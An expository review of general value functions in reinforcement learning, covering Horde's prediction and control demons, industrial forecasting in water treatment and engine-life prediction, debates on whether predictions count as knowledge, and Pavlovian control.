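White and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that the robot could calculate without following the target policy. They chose the mean squared projected Bellman error, which is the quantity that GTD(λ) reduces as it learns. The estimate reuses three things that the algorithm already computes, namely the temporal-difference error δ, the eligibility trace e and the second set of weights w:

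error ≈ (running average of δe) · w

If a demon's predictions are too low in some situation, δ tends to be positive there and the average moves away from 0. Once the remaining errors are only chance variation, they cancel out and the estimate approaches 0. The running average also weights each step using the ratio ρ. In a version that needs less memory, each demon averages the number δ(e · w) and stores only one extra value.

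The researchers first tried the estimate in a simulated chain of seven states, where they could calculate the true projected Bellman error. The estimate followed the true value closely, even though the target policy moved right 95% of the time and the behaviour policy only 20%. They then tested the estimate on the robot with 265 of the earlier questions, resetting all the prediction weights to 0 partway through. The estimate and the error from direct tests both rose after the reset and fell again as the demons relearned, though the estimate reacted more slowly.

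The robot then learned 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies, at time scales of up to two seconds. A desktop computer updated all of them in 85 milliseconds per step. The errors estimated with this measure fell over seven hours of random movement. The robot never switched to any of the thousand policies, and the predictions did not affect what it did.

The experiment shows clearly that a robot can learn about a thousand policies in real time, but the evidence that the predictions were accurate is indirect. As with the robot that could not tell three steps from two, the projected Bellman error can be 0 when the predictions are wrong. The estimate of this error also starts at 0, because w starts at 0, so a low value early in learning is not evidence of accuracy. The best evidence for the measure is that it changed in line with direct tests on the 265 questions, but those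 questions concerned only five very simple policies.

### Forecasts in a water treatment plant

Later industrial work has also used GVFs to forecast what will happen under existing operations. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used data from a drinking-water plant with 480 sensors, each read every second. The plant draws water from a river, treats it with chemicals and pulls it through a filter, which it regularly cleans by running water backwards through it. Spring thaws, heavy rain and sensor cleaning all change the readings, and the sensors cannot detect most of these causes in advance.

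The researchers trained a neural network on four days of recorded data and had it make predictions through the fifth. In a longer test, they trained on a month of data and tested on the following week. They used plain temporal-difference learning, which is not guaranteed to be stable with a neural network, and found that it worked well. Networks that kept learning during the test period made significantly better predictions than networks that stopped learning beforehand.

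The GVF predictions also had a lower normalised error than forecasts of the reading a fixed number of steps ahead by a network of the same size. However, a GVF predicts a sum of many future readings, which smooths out brief spikes, while a fixed-step forecast predicts a single reading. Janjua and colleagues expected the smoother target to be easier to learn. An operator who needs to know the pressure in exactly 100 seconds would still need the fixed-step forecast.

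The researchers simulated live use by replaying recorded data in order, so the predictions did not affect the plant. They describe this as equivalent to making predictions on the real system, which is true only because the predictions changed nothing. If a forecast of cloudy water had led someone to add more chemicals, the recording would no longer show what happened next.

In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the learning rate for this kind of system before it goes live. They built a model of a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, using more than two years of readings from a filtration pilot there. The model finds similar moments in the past and generates new readings from what followed them. They could then test learning rates on the model.

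With a week of data, the stand-in generally ranked the learning rates in the right order, but it was less successful at reproducing the conditions of a particular later month. On the real recordings, very low learning rates worked well when the system started predicting soon after the training period, but did worse when it started up to three months later and had more to relearn. Coblin and colleagues describe their agent as passive, with no external reward and no actions that influence the plant.

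### Remaining machine life

GVFs can also predict how long a machine will last, much as they predicted when the robot would stop. In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) define remaining life as a GVF with a cumulant of 1 for each operating cycle, summed until the machine fails. A second kind of GVF predicts how the machine will fail. Its cumulant is 1 when the machine fails in a particular way, such as through a fault in one component, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its value is the probability of that kind of failure.

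These definitions need only a process that moves from one state to the next, a signal to add up and a rule for when to stop. They contain no actions, rewards or notion of optimal behaviour. Yan and colleagues also leave out the target policy, because the way people run the machine is already part of the process.

Temporal-difference learning has a practical advantage here, because maintenance records are often incomplete. Suppose a record covers an engine only from cycle 80 to cycle 81. The record doesn't show how long the engine lasted, so a method that needs to know when the engine failed can't use it. Temporal-difference learning can still learn from the record, because if the engine survived cycle 80, its expected remaining life at that point is one cycle more than the remaining life predicted from its next state.

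The researchers tested this on NASA's C-MAPSS data from simulated jet engines. They compared temporal-difference learning with the same type of network trained directly on known outcomes. In one test, both methods had complete records. In another, they had a small share of the data, cut into short anonymous fragments, and the direct method could use only fragments that included a failure. The table gives the average error in predicted remaining life, as a fraction of the engine's lifetime.

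| Engine data | Complete records: temporal-difference | Complete records: direct | 10% as fragments: temporal-difference | 10% as fragments: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one fault type | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
| Six conditions, one fault type | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.633 |
| One condition, two fault types | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.653 |
| Six conditions, two fault types | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.244 | 0.618 |

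With complete records, temporal-difference learning was somewhat better than the direct method. A third method, which first estimates the engine's overall health, beat it on the simplest data with an error of 0.211. With only fragments of the records, the direct method's errors rose sharply, while those of temporal-difference learning rose only slightly. Even so, an error of 0.2 means a forecast was off by a fifth of the engine's life on average.

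These figures may be optimistic because, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, they chose each method's settings by looking at results on the test engines. The reference answers for fault type may also be wrong, because C-MAPSS does not record which fault each engine had and the researchers inferred the faults by grouping engines with similar sensor readings.

The discount also changes what the fault predictions mean. For the engines, the researchers used a discount of 0.995 per cycle, which gives more weight to faults that act quickly. If two faults are equally likely, but one would stop the engine in 10 cycles and the other in 200, their discounted values are about 0.48 and 0.18. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 makes the faster fault appear to have a 72% chance when its real chance is 50%. The rescaled number is a useful measure of urgency, but it would mislead a mechanic who read it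 as a probability.

The forecasts could not affect the engines because the simulated histories were already complete. Yan and colleagues leave using the forecasts to make maintenance decisions for future work.

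## Whether an accurate prediction is knowledge

The researchers who built Horde hoped that an agent could go beyond forecasting sensor readings and express what it knows about its world as predictions of its own future experience. The agent could then check that knowledge by comparing the predictions with what happens. Researchers call this idea predictive knowledge.

### Knowledge that an agent can check

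Sutton (2001) argued that a program should check its own knowledge, because otherwise its designers have the burden of making sure that everything it knows is correct. Checking knowledge is much harder than storing it. "There is a book on the table" takes one line to write down, but checking it involves everything one would see and feel on picking up the book. A program that stores only the sentence can't detect when someone takes the book away.

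In later lecture slides, Sutton shortens the thesis to "to know is to predict experience". He presents it as the last of four steps by which AI has come to rely on experience, and he thinks these steps make AI more grounded, learnable and scalable. An earlier step uses reward to define goals in terms of experience. Goals and knowledge are therefore separate steps in his scheme, although value functions can express both.

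Ring (2021) goes further in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, a paper he had largely finished by 2013. He hypothesizes that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions of what one would sense if one acted in certain ways. "My keys are in my pocket" becomes "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys", with some probability attached. As with any GVF, the prediction can be right even if one never reaches into the pocket.

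Ring contrasts this with CYC, a huge database of facts that people wrote by hand. Its website once asked visitors to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. According to Ring, people can answer without having weighed a cane because they imagine lifting one and predict how it would feel.

### From a fingertip to a doorway

To show how such predictions could become abstract, Ring imagines a robot in a world of rooms and corridors. It has a camera with a narrow view and a finger with a touch sensor at the tip. At each step it can roll forward or back, turn 30 degrees either way, or extend the finger. It starts with no information about what its signals mean, and even the camera's pixels arrive in scrambled order.

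The lowest prediction, touch, is what the sensor will read if the robot extends its finger now. The next, touch-left, is what the touch prediction will be after one turn to the left. Repeating this gives twelve predictions, arranged around the robot like the numbers on a clock. Suppose the robot faces a wall within reach, so touch is 1. If it turns right, touch-left should become 1, because turning back would make it face the wall again. After another right turn, the 1 moves one place further round the clock. This way, the robot can keep track of a wall behind it without seeing it.

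Higher layers combine these predictions with ways of behaving. The distance to an obstacle is the number of forward steps until the robot could turn and touch something. A wall is something the robot can roll beside for many steps while keeping it close. A room has walls nearby in four directions, and a doorway has something close on both sides and a room a short way ahead. All these definitions are ultimately based on the one touch sensor. They are also relative to the robot, so its "distance" to the same wall grows if the floor becomes slippery.

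The robot is hypothetical. Ring assumes a learner that finds any pattern its inputs contain, allows it as much experience as it needs, and chooses every prediction himself. He leaves open how an agent would decide what to predict. His argument makes it plausible that one can define a doorway in terms of touch, but not that a real robot would learn the definition. Each layer also learns from the estimates below it, so a bad touch prediction could make all the predictions above it wrong.

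### Truth and justification

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) ask when a prediction counts as knowledge. They start with a traditional philosophical analysis, in which a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have a justification for it. They set belief aside and treat a prediction as true to the extent that it matches the return the agent later observes. This standard is close to the one Sutton and colleagues proposed.

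The justification requirement is meant to exclude luck. Someone who makes up directions to a café may be right, but doesn't know the way. On one account, a belief is justified if the believer has good reasons or evidence for it. Under reliabilism, the belief only has to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Reliabilism seems to suit GVFs, because anyone can count a demon's errors even though the demon can't give reasons for its predictions.

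Kearney and Pilarski argue that reliability is not enough to make a prediction knowledge. They use a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver passing through a district full of fake barns happens to look at a real one and correctly judges it to be a barn. Suppose the driver would be wrong about nineteen in twenty apparent barns in this district, but right about nearly all of them across the country. Whether the driver is reliable then depends on the area over which reliability is measured.

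A general value function (GVF) can make an accurate prediction by chance, since even a random number may match the return perfectly at one step. A longer test is better evidence, but testing every state is impractical, and according to Kearney and Pilarski no fact about the world determines which smaller set of states is the right one to use.

A low error can also mislead, as in data from a person controlling a robotic arm. Two GVFs predicted the elbow's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, with the same question functions and learning rule, and differed only in their features. One estimate rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other just followed the current angle, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

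A reliabilist who judged by error alone would have to prefer the estimate that anticipates nothing. An elbow often stays where it is, and "no change" is then a good forecast. That forecast fails when the arm starts or stops moving, which is when a prediction would be most useful to a controller. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that an estimate needs some justification besides its record of accuracy, and suggest looking for it in signals from inside the learning process. They don't say what would be sufficient, and reliabilism is the only theory of justification they examine closely.

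### An estimate with more error and more use

*What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) gives a cleaner example, with a signal that switches between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.3. One estimate repeats the signal's last value. The other rises before the signal rises and falls before it falls, but doesn't match the return exactly. The estimate that repeats the last value again has the lower total error.

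A simpler example shows where the error comes from. A robot predicts the next reading of its bumper, which is 1 during a twenty-step collision and 0 otherwise, and it brakes when the estimate passes 0.5. An estimate that repeats the current reading is wrong only twice, on the step before the collision and on its last step. Another estimate changes at the right moments but rises only to 0.6, so it is off by 0.4 on twenty steps.

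| | Repeats the current reading | Changes on time, but rises only to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 2 | 8 |
| Total squared error | 2 | 3.2 |
| Total error if the step before the collision counts twenty times | 21 | 15.6 |
| Warning before the collision | None | One step |

A perfect prediction would have no error and would also warn of the collision, so accuracy and usefulness don't conflict in general. But when two estimates are both flawed, the more accurate one may be less useful, depending on which errors matter. An unweighted total of the errors counts every step equally, and most steps are uneventful. White and Sutton's interest function allows more weight on the step before the collision, which ranks the estimate with the better warning first.

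But a designer can choose that weight only if they know the robot will use the prediction to brake. If the robot used the same number to record how long it had been in contact with something, the repeating estimate would be better, because its values add up to the correct total of 20 steps, while the other estimate's values add up to 12.

### Touch predictions in Minecraft

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when other predictions depend on a bad one. They built the first two layers of Ring's robot in the video game Minecraft. The agent moved around a pen of 30 by 30 blocks, with a different colour at the base of each wall. It sensed whether it was touching something and used 100 pixels, chosen at random, from an image of 320 by 480.

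The researchers compared two networks that each predicted touch, touch-left and touch-right, using the same question functions. In one network, the touch prediction used tile coding. In the other, it had a single feature that was always 1, so its estimate did not depend on what the agent could see at that moment. The estimate changed only when learning changed its one weight, and in practice it followed the touch sensor. Touch-left and touch-right had adequate features in both networks, but they used their own network's touch estimate as their cumulant.

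The experiment ran for 250,000 steps in each of 30 trials. The researchers measured error with the running estimate of projected Bellman error that White and colleagues had tested on their robot. By this measure, the single-feature touch prediction was better because it accumulated error more slowly. The touch-left and touch-right predictions that depended on it accumulated slightly more error than those in the other network, but the gap was small enough to overlook.

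The pen was simple enough for the researchers to compare the predictions with the positions of the walls. They averaged 150 cases, five from each trial, in which the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right. The predictions that depended on tile-coded touch matched the walls' positions better. In the other network, touch-right rose before the agent had turned, and touch-left kept predicting a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from it.

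The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy than the elbow data because, as Kearney and colleagues acknowledge, an inaccurate prediction can also have a low value on this measure. If a wall is within reach on one step in ten, a constant estimate of 0.1 is too low by 0.9 on that step and too high by 0.1 on the other nine. The errors cancel, so the measure can fall to 0 even though the estimate is the same whether or not a wall is within reach.

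The more useful touch prediction was also the more accurate one when compared with the real walls. The experiment does show that an agent can't safely use this measure to choose which predictions to build on, which is a serious problem for an agent that has few other ways to evaluate predictions about policies it never follows. In the 2023 journal version, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski extend the warning to laser welding and self-driving vehicles, where engineers also judge predictions by their error.

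### Looking at the learned features

Another way to evaluate a prediction is to look at which features it has come to rely on. Each weight has its own step size, which adjusts as the agent learns. If recent updates to a weight all push in the same direction, one larger update would have been more efficient, so its step size grows. If the updates keep reversing, they are overshooting, so the step size shrinks. A relevant feature should therefore end up with a large weight and a small step size.

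Kearney and colleagues adapted this method to GTD(λ) and repeated the Minecraft experiment. The step sizes alone distinguished the two networks' touch-left and touch-right predictions. They stayed at about 0.25 in the network with the single-feature touch prediction and fell in the other. But the two touch predictions had similar step sizes late in learning, so the researchers divided the absolute value of each weight by its step size. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 scores 50 and a weight of 0.05 scores 5. The single feature's small weight gave it a low score, which distinguished it from tile-coded touch.

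An agent can compute this score as it learns, without knowing where the walls are. However, the researchers tested it only on two networks that they had designed so that one was plainly inadequate. The score also depends on units, since measuring a cumulant in millimetres instead of metres makes the weights a thousand times larger. A prediction with relevant, stable features would score well even if it had no use. The score is closer to a test of justification than of usefulness, because it helps show whether an estimate is based on what the agent senses.

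### Whether predictions add up to concepts

Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, raise a different objection, which would apply even to accurate and useful predictions. They note that predictive agents have had great difficulty with objects, which are relatively easy for programs that get their categories from people. They use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to explain this difficulty.

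Kearney and Oxton use the example of smoke above a forest. A person senses the smoke (sensation) and associates it with fire (perception). To conclude that people are camping, the person must also apply a general concept, a campfire as opposed to a forest fire, to this particular smoke (generality). In a GVF, the raw observations supply sensation and the learned estimate supplies perception by relating observations and actions to a signal, but Kearney and Oxton find nothing that supplies generality.

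An agent may accurately predict how soon it will bump into a wall. But it can't tell from the prediction that this is the same wall it bumped into 10 and 100 steps ago, because the estimate blends all its experience of situations with the same features. Kearney and Oxton conclude that predictions alone don't produce concepts. They suggest building models from predictions so that the agent can compare one situation with another.

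This objection is stronger against a collection of separate demons, like Horde's, than against Ring's layers. Ring would distinguish a kitchen from other rooms partly by how the robot can get from one to another, which already relates predictions to one another, though he hasn't shown that a robot could learn to do this. The argument also depends on Peirce's theory of signs, and Kearney and Oxton accept that some other theories don't require generality. They answer that calling GVFs meaningful under another theory wouldn't help a robot recognise a wall.

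### Using a prediction as a fact or as a goal

Kearney and colleagues hold that the purpose of a prediction is to inform decisions. One could make the stronger claim that a prediction has content only when it is used. On that view, the 2,160 predictions in the nexting experiment would describe nothing, because the robot never used them to choose its movements. Its light estimate would still rise before the robot reached the lamp, as a barometer falls before a storm, but the estimate would not be about anything until someone read it.

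What a robot does with an estimate seems relevant to what the estimate is about. For example, an estimate that repeats the bumper reading is a poor prediction of the next reading but a perfect record of the current one. Sutton and colleagues hold that the question functions determine what an estimate is about, whether or not the robot uses it. Even someone who requires an estimate to have a use could find one in the nexting experiment. Temporal-difference learning uses each new estimate in the target for the previous one, so only an estimate that nothing reads or updates would have no use.

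The stricter view, that an unused number describes nothing, matters for action values. If it is right, an action value can't begin as a plain description and become a directive when a system uses it, because all its content has to come from use. Use doesn't have to supply description and direction together, as it does in the hen's call, since a system can use a prediction as a fact without using it as a goal.

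In one of Ring's examples, a home robot predicts how likely it is to succeed if it tries to recharge from its present position. The estimate is high only near the charger, so the robot can use it as a landmark to work out where it is. The robot can also learn a policy that maximises the estimate, which takes it to the charger. Ring lists using an estimate as an input to other predictions and maximising it as separate ways of building on it.

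A robot can use the estimate as a landmark either to reach the charger or to keep away from it. It might head for the charger if its battery is low, or stay away if it has orders to leave the charger free. Something other than the estimate, such as a reward, has to determine which. Once a policy maximises the estimate, higher values count as better, which fixes the direction of action. In the Minecraft experiment, the touch estimate was used as a fact. The touch-left and touch-right predictions were learned from it, so a bad estimate made them wrong about the walls, but using it this way would not make an agent seek or avoid walls.

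## Prediction demons and control demons: the same formula with a different target policy

Sutton and colleagues call some of Horde's demons control demons. In every state, a control demon's target policy takes the action with the highest value in the demon's current estimate, so the policy changes as the demon learns. A prediction demon has a target policy fixed in advance, such as always driving forward. Both kinds have a cumulant, a termination rule and weights, and estimate an expected return with the same formula.

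Sutton and colleagues remark that a control demon can learn how to reach a goal, while a prediction demon learns something more like a set of "declarative facts". Some general value functions (GVFs) in Horde therefore do have goals. Later descriptions sometimes omit the control demons. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) describes the demons only as learning different predictive components of the environment, whereas *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) mentions both predictive and goal-oriented questions.

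*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between prediction, which evaluates a given policy, and control, which finds the policy the agent should use. An ordinary agent follows the policy it is improving, so its behaviour changes as it learns. A control demon improves only its target policy. The word "control" can therefore mislead, because the robot can keep following some other policy, in which case the demon's learning doesn't affect what the robot does.

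### Two demons at a fork

Suppose a robot starts at A, where moving left leads to B and moving right leads to C. At B, one action gives a light reading of 1 and the other gives 0. At C, both actions give 0.6. The episode then ends, and there is no discount. Two demons use the light reading as their cumulant. The prediction demon's target policy picks every action at random, and the control demon's is greedy.

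| Values at A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction demon (random target policy) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Control demon (greedy target policy) | 1 | 0.6 |

The ranking reverses, although both demons' values are exactly right. A robot that goes left and then picks at random will end in the light half the time, for an average of 0.5, while one that goes left and then takes the better action will always get 1.

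The demons' learning rules differ in a single operation. When the robot moves left and arrives at B, the cumulant is 0, so each demon's target is its own estimate of what follows. Suppose both have learned that the bright action is worth 1 and the dark one 0. The prediction demon averages these values and gets 0.5, while the control demon takes the larger and gets 1. Neither target depends on which action the robot takes next, so a robot that chooses every action by coin toss gives both demons all the experience they need.

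Neither set of values moves the robot. It tosses a coin before the demons have learned anything and keeps tossing it afterwards, with an average reading of 0.55. For the values to affect its movements, someone has to give the robot an action-selection rule that uses them, and there is more than one such rule:

| | Take the highest value | Take the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Using the prediction demon's values | Goes right and gets 0.6 | Goes left, then takes the dark action and gets 0 |
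| Using the control demon's values | Goes left, then takes the bright action and gets 1 | Goes right and gets 0.6 |

Choosing the action with the lowest value under the prediction demon lets the robot avoid light perfectly. Choosing the highest-value action to find light works less well. The robot gets 0.6, which is better than the 0.55 it got by tossing coins, as the policy improvement theorem guarantees. It would need a second round of evaluation to learn that going left is worth 1 when it no longer chooses at random.

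The control demon's values are the best guide for finding light but a poor one for avoiding it. Going left has a value of 1 because the target policy takes the bright action at B, which a robot avoiding light would never do. A greedy target policy thus makes values better suited to one use than another, but it doesn't determine whether they are used that way.

### When both kinds of demon have the same values

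Suppose the designer gives a prediction demon the fixed target policy "go left, then take the bright action". Its values at A, B and C are the same as the control demon's (1 and 0.6 at A), so nobody could tell the two demons apart from their final values.

If the two actions at B swapped their effects and the robot kept tossing coins, the two demons would learn different values for going left. The prediction demon's value would fall to 0, because its target policy would now lead to the dark. The control demon's target policy would switch to the other action as its estimates changed, so its value would return to 1.

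This flexibility makes the control demon's question harder to define. By Sutton and colleagues' standard, an estimate is accurate if it matches the true value for the target policy, but here the target policy depends on the estimate. If the robot hasn't yet tried the bright action, and the demon's initial estimates happen to be higher for the dark one, the true value of going left under the demon's current target policy is 0. Once the robot tries the bright action and the demon learns from it, the true value becomes 1, although the world hasn't changed. Comparing the demon's estimates with the values of the best possible policy instead gives a fixed standard.

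The same circularity can cause problems during learning, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch a greedy policy from one action to another. *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) points out that repeatedly evaluating the greedy policy may have no fixed point (a set of estimates where the process could settle) when an agent can only approximate its values. The paper contrasts greedy policies with those that change smoothly with the estimates, such as the Boltzmann rule.

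A prediction demon can use a control demon's policy as its target policy. Sutton and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the light sensor will have a high reading if the robot follows a wall for as long as it can. One demon learns to follow walls, and another predicts the light under that policy. At the fork, a third demon might predict how warm the robot will get if it follows the light-seeking policy, which may be quite bad at finding warmth. A control demon's target policy is greedy with respect to the demon's own estimates, so the third demon is a prediction demon even though its target policy seeks light.

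### Learning to maximise eight sensors

Sutton and colleagues tested whether control demons could learn in parallel from behaviour unrelated to their goals. The Critterbot stayed in one place and chose at random between spinning left, spinning right and stopping, with a 50% bias toward repeating its last action. Eight control demons learned from this behaviour with GQ(λ) over 100,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Each demon used one sensor's reading as its cumulant and a discount of 0.98, which gives a time scale of about five seconds. The sensors were four infrared distance sensors, a magnetometer, a wheel-speed sensor, a temperature sensor and a sensor for the charging station's infrared beacon.

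Delp (2011), in *Experiments in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with the GQ(λ) Algorithm*, describes the experiment at greater length and gives a slightly higher figure of 114,000 steps from a single run of three and a half hours. Delp's computer could reliably update at most eight demons within one time step. Delp left out the light sensors because the laboratory light changed over the day, which could have distorted the comparisons.

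For seven of the eight sensors, the best policy is to turn to a particular direction and stop there, but two things make this harder than it sounds. First, the magnetometer works much like a compass but gives the same reading when the robot faces east as when it faces west. The demons could distinguish the two using a distance sensor on the robot's side, which gave a high reading when the sensor faced a nearby wall. Second, the robot takes up to 0.3 seconds to come to rest, so a policy that waits until the robot faces the right way before stopping will overshoot. The features therefore included a wheel's speed.

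To test a demon, the researchers switched learning off and gave the demon control of the robot for 250 steps, or 25 seconds. At each step, the robot took the action with the highest value in that demon's estimate. They tested each demon 30 times, ten from each of three starting directions. All eight learned to perform close to the best possible. Under the magnetometer demon, the robot turned clockwise and stopped where the reading was highest. Under the wheel-speed demon, it kept spinning. Under one of the distance-sensor demons, it overshot slightly before settling. The beacon demon's average reading could not exceed 0.5, because the beacon flashes on and off.

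In separate runs, a single demon that controlled the robot while it learned took about 25,000 steps to perform similarly well. Eight such runs in a row would take 200,000 steps, and learning all eight at once from random spinning took about half as many. Sutton and colleagues suggest that thousands or millions more demons could have learned from the same spinning, but they tested only eight in this experiment.

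Until a test began, a random rule chose the robot's actions and the learned policies had no effect on them. The robot could not have followed all of those policies at once. For example, when it faced the direction with the highest magnetometer reading, the magnetometer demon's target policy was to stop and the wheel-speed demon's was to keep spinning. Learning was off during the tests, so each demon's weights were the same just before and just after it took control, and the robot's behaviour changed because a different rule was choosing its actions.

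The separation between the demons and the robot's behaviour also mattered for the mathematics. Delp notes that the proof of stability for this kind of control learning requires a behaviour policy that stays fixed, which a random rule does. If the robot had acted on the demons' changing estimates while they learned, this condition would have failed. (The proof was for a version without eligibility traces, which Delp added.)

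### Driving to a light

The second control experiment gave the robot much more freedom. At each half-second step, the Critterbot set each of its three wheels at random to forward, backward or stop, giving 27 possible actions. It wandered for 61,200 steps, or about 8.5 hours, around a pen with a bright light near the floor on one side.

Sutton and colleagues trained the control demon after the robot had finished wandering, in two passes over the recording, so the demon's learned values could not have influenced the robot's movements. The demon's cumulant was the scaled reading of the front light sensor, and its discount was 0.9.

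The researchers then put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, and gave the demon control. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light. Under the random policy, it wandered all over the pen over the same length of time. White reports eight tests, four with the light on the south side and four with it on the west. In all eight, the robot reached the light and stayed there.

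White adds that the researchers set the second step size of GQ(λ) to 0, which turns off the correction that protects the algorithm from diverging. The experiment is good evidence that a demon can learn a goal-directed policy from aimless behaviour, but it doesn't show that the correction works.

Giving one demon control of the robot was the simplest way to use what it had learned. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that their comments on other ways a robot could use its GVFs were only suggestive.

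### Three separate choices

A typical reinforcement learning agent predicts reward, learns about a greedy policy and uses the predictions to act. These involve three separate choices:

- The cumulant can be the reward or some other signal.
- The target policy can be greedy with respect to the learned values or not.
- The action-selection rule can consult the values or ignore them.

Delp retells a standard example in which only the target policy changes. An agent has to walk to a goal across a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step has a reward of −1, and a step off the cliff has a reward of −100. The agent picks a random direction one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

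Q-learning, the best-known method for learning the values of a greedy policy, finds a short path along the cliff. Sarsa learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves, and finds a path several steps away from the edge. With four directions to choose from, an agent next to the cliff has a 1 in 40 chance of stepping off at each step, which carries an average penalty of 2.5. Over ten steps the penalty averages 25, while moving one row away from the edge and back adds only two steps to the walk. Q-learning's values leave out this risk because its greedy target policy never makes a random move.

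Both agents have the same reward and action-selection rule, and both consult their values. But Sarsa doesn't fit neatly into either of Horde's two kinds of demon, because its target policy is neither given in advance nor greedy. White defines control demons more broadly, as any demons that learn their target policy, and gives the greedy policy as an example.

Agents can also consult values for signals other than reward. For example, the artificial arm predicted which joint its user would move next, and White reports that later work used such predictions to adapt the order in which the arm offered its joints. White adds that Edwards and colleagues (2014) had the system learn while an amputee was using the arm, which significantly improved the user's experience. An arm that offers the joint with the highest prediction first picks the highest value, as a greedy agent does. But the aim is to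 predict what the user wants, and a joint that moves further than the user intended would be a failure.

White also describes a robot that did not use its predictions while a person drove it. A prediction demon on an iRobot Create, a small two-wheeled robot, estimated how soon the robot would bump into a wall if it drove forward. The demon learned from three minutes of random driving towards and away from a wall. White then switched learning off, and someone drove the robot by remote control for about two minutes. The prediction rose as the robot approached the wall and fell as it backed away, even when the driver turned back before the robot touched the wall. White judged this by eye and did not measure the error.

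The Create usually could not directly measure its distance from the wall, so the demon used its previous prediction as an input to its next. The robot therefore used the prediction as information about its position, although the driver chose every movement.

### The critic in an actor-critic agent

So far, each set of values has either chosen the robot's actions or had no effect on them. In an actor-critic agent, the values influence behaviour without choosing actions. The actor is a learned policy with its own weights, which give the probability of each action directly. The critic is a learned value function that predicts the reward the actor will get.

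During training, the critic's temporal-difference error determines how the actor changes. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse.

Suppose the light reading at the fork is the reward, and the actor starts by choosing at random. The critic first learns the values of this policy, which are 0.55 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. Moving left from A then gives an error of 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the actor becomes slightly less likely to go left. But taking the bright action at B gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the actor becomes much more likely to take it.

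When the actor takes the bright action 80% of the time, the correct value for B is 0.8. If the actor still chose evenly at A, the value there would be 0.7, and moving left would give an error of +0.1, so the actor would start to favour the left. The critic's errors train the actor to find the light without the actor ever comparing values.

*Policy Gradient Methods*, a textbook chapter, notes that policy gradient agents can choose actions without consulting a value function, even if they used one to learn the policy. Murphy's general diagram of an agent shows the policy picking the action and includes no value function. The critic affects what the actor learns, but deleting it after training would not change how the agent acts. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, needs its values to choose each action.

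The table gives a case for each combination of the three choices. The critic's target policy is the actor's own policy, which is not greedy with respect to the critic's values. The second row is based on Delp's example of a company that studies its past decisions to improve future profits.

| Cumulant | Target policy | Does the rule consult the values? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Greedy | Yes | Q-learning on the cliff walk |
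| Reward | Greedy | No | Q-learning on a company's old records, before the company acts on the results |
| Reward | Not greedy | Yes | Sarsa on the cliff walk |
| Reward | Not greedy | No | The critic of an actor-critic agent that has finished training |
| Another signal | Greedy | Yes | The light-seeking demon after it took control |
| Another signal | Greedy | No | The eight sensor demons while the robot spun at random |
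| Another signal | Not greedy | Yes | The artificial arm that ordered its joints by their predictions |
| Another signal | Not greedy | No | The bump predictions while a person drove the robot |

The first column depends on the task as well as the signal. Sutton and colleagues say that their robot had no main task, so the light reading was not the reward for one, although Delp calls the readings that the sensor demons maximised "rewards". If someone had wanted the Critterbot to find the lamp, they could have declared the light reading to be its reward, and the same demon trained on the same recording would have learned the same weights.

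## How a prediction can trigger a fixed response, in machines and in animals

An agent can act on a prediction without comparing the values of different actions. In the simplest arrangement, the agent makes one fixed response whenever the prediction passes a threshold. Researchers call this Pavlovian control, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a bell that came before food.

### A prediction, a threshold and a response

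Food in a dog's mouth makes the dog salivate without any learning, but the saliva takes a moment to flow. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, point out that a dog that expects food when it hears a bell can start salivating sooner, so that saliva is ready when the food arrives. Learning changes only the timing of the response, because evolution has already connected food with salivation.

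A program can work in the same way. It takes one action if a certain stimulus is present or if its prediction of that stimulus is above a threshold, and another action otherwise. Pilarski and colleagues cite for this rule both Modayil and Sutton's *Prediction Driven Behavior* (2014) and later work by Dalrymple and colleagues on stimulating the spinal cord to produce walking.

A sailing robot could have a rule that lowers the sail whenever the wind is strong or the predicted wind is above a threshold. Before any learning, the robot lowers the sail only when a gust hits. Once it has learned that air pressure drops before a gust, it lowers the sail several seconds earlier. It will never try raising the sail instead, because learning changes only the prediction. A designer who wanted the robot to catch the gusts could connect the same prediction to raising the sail.

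The choice of target policy matters if the response can prevent the predicted event. Suppose a robot brakes whenever it predicts a collision, and the prediction is about its own behaviour, including the braking. Braking prevents collisions, so the correct prediction falls, and after enough learning the robot may no longer brake early enough. A prediction about what would happen if the robot kept driving forward avoids this problem, because off-policy learning excludes the steps on which the robot braked.

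The link can also be more complex than a single switch. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that a stronger prediction could produce a stronger response, or that a rule could combine several predictions. For example, an animal could salivate for meat, but not while it is running.

### Passing the prediction to another agent

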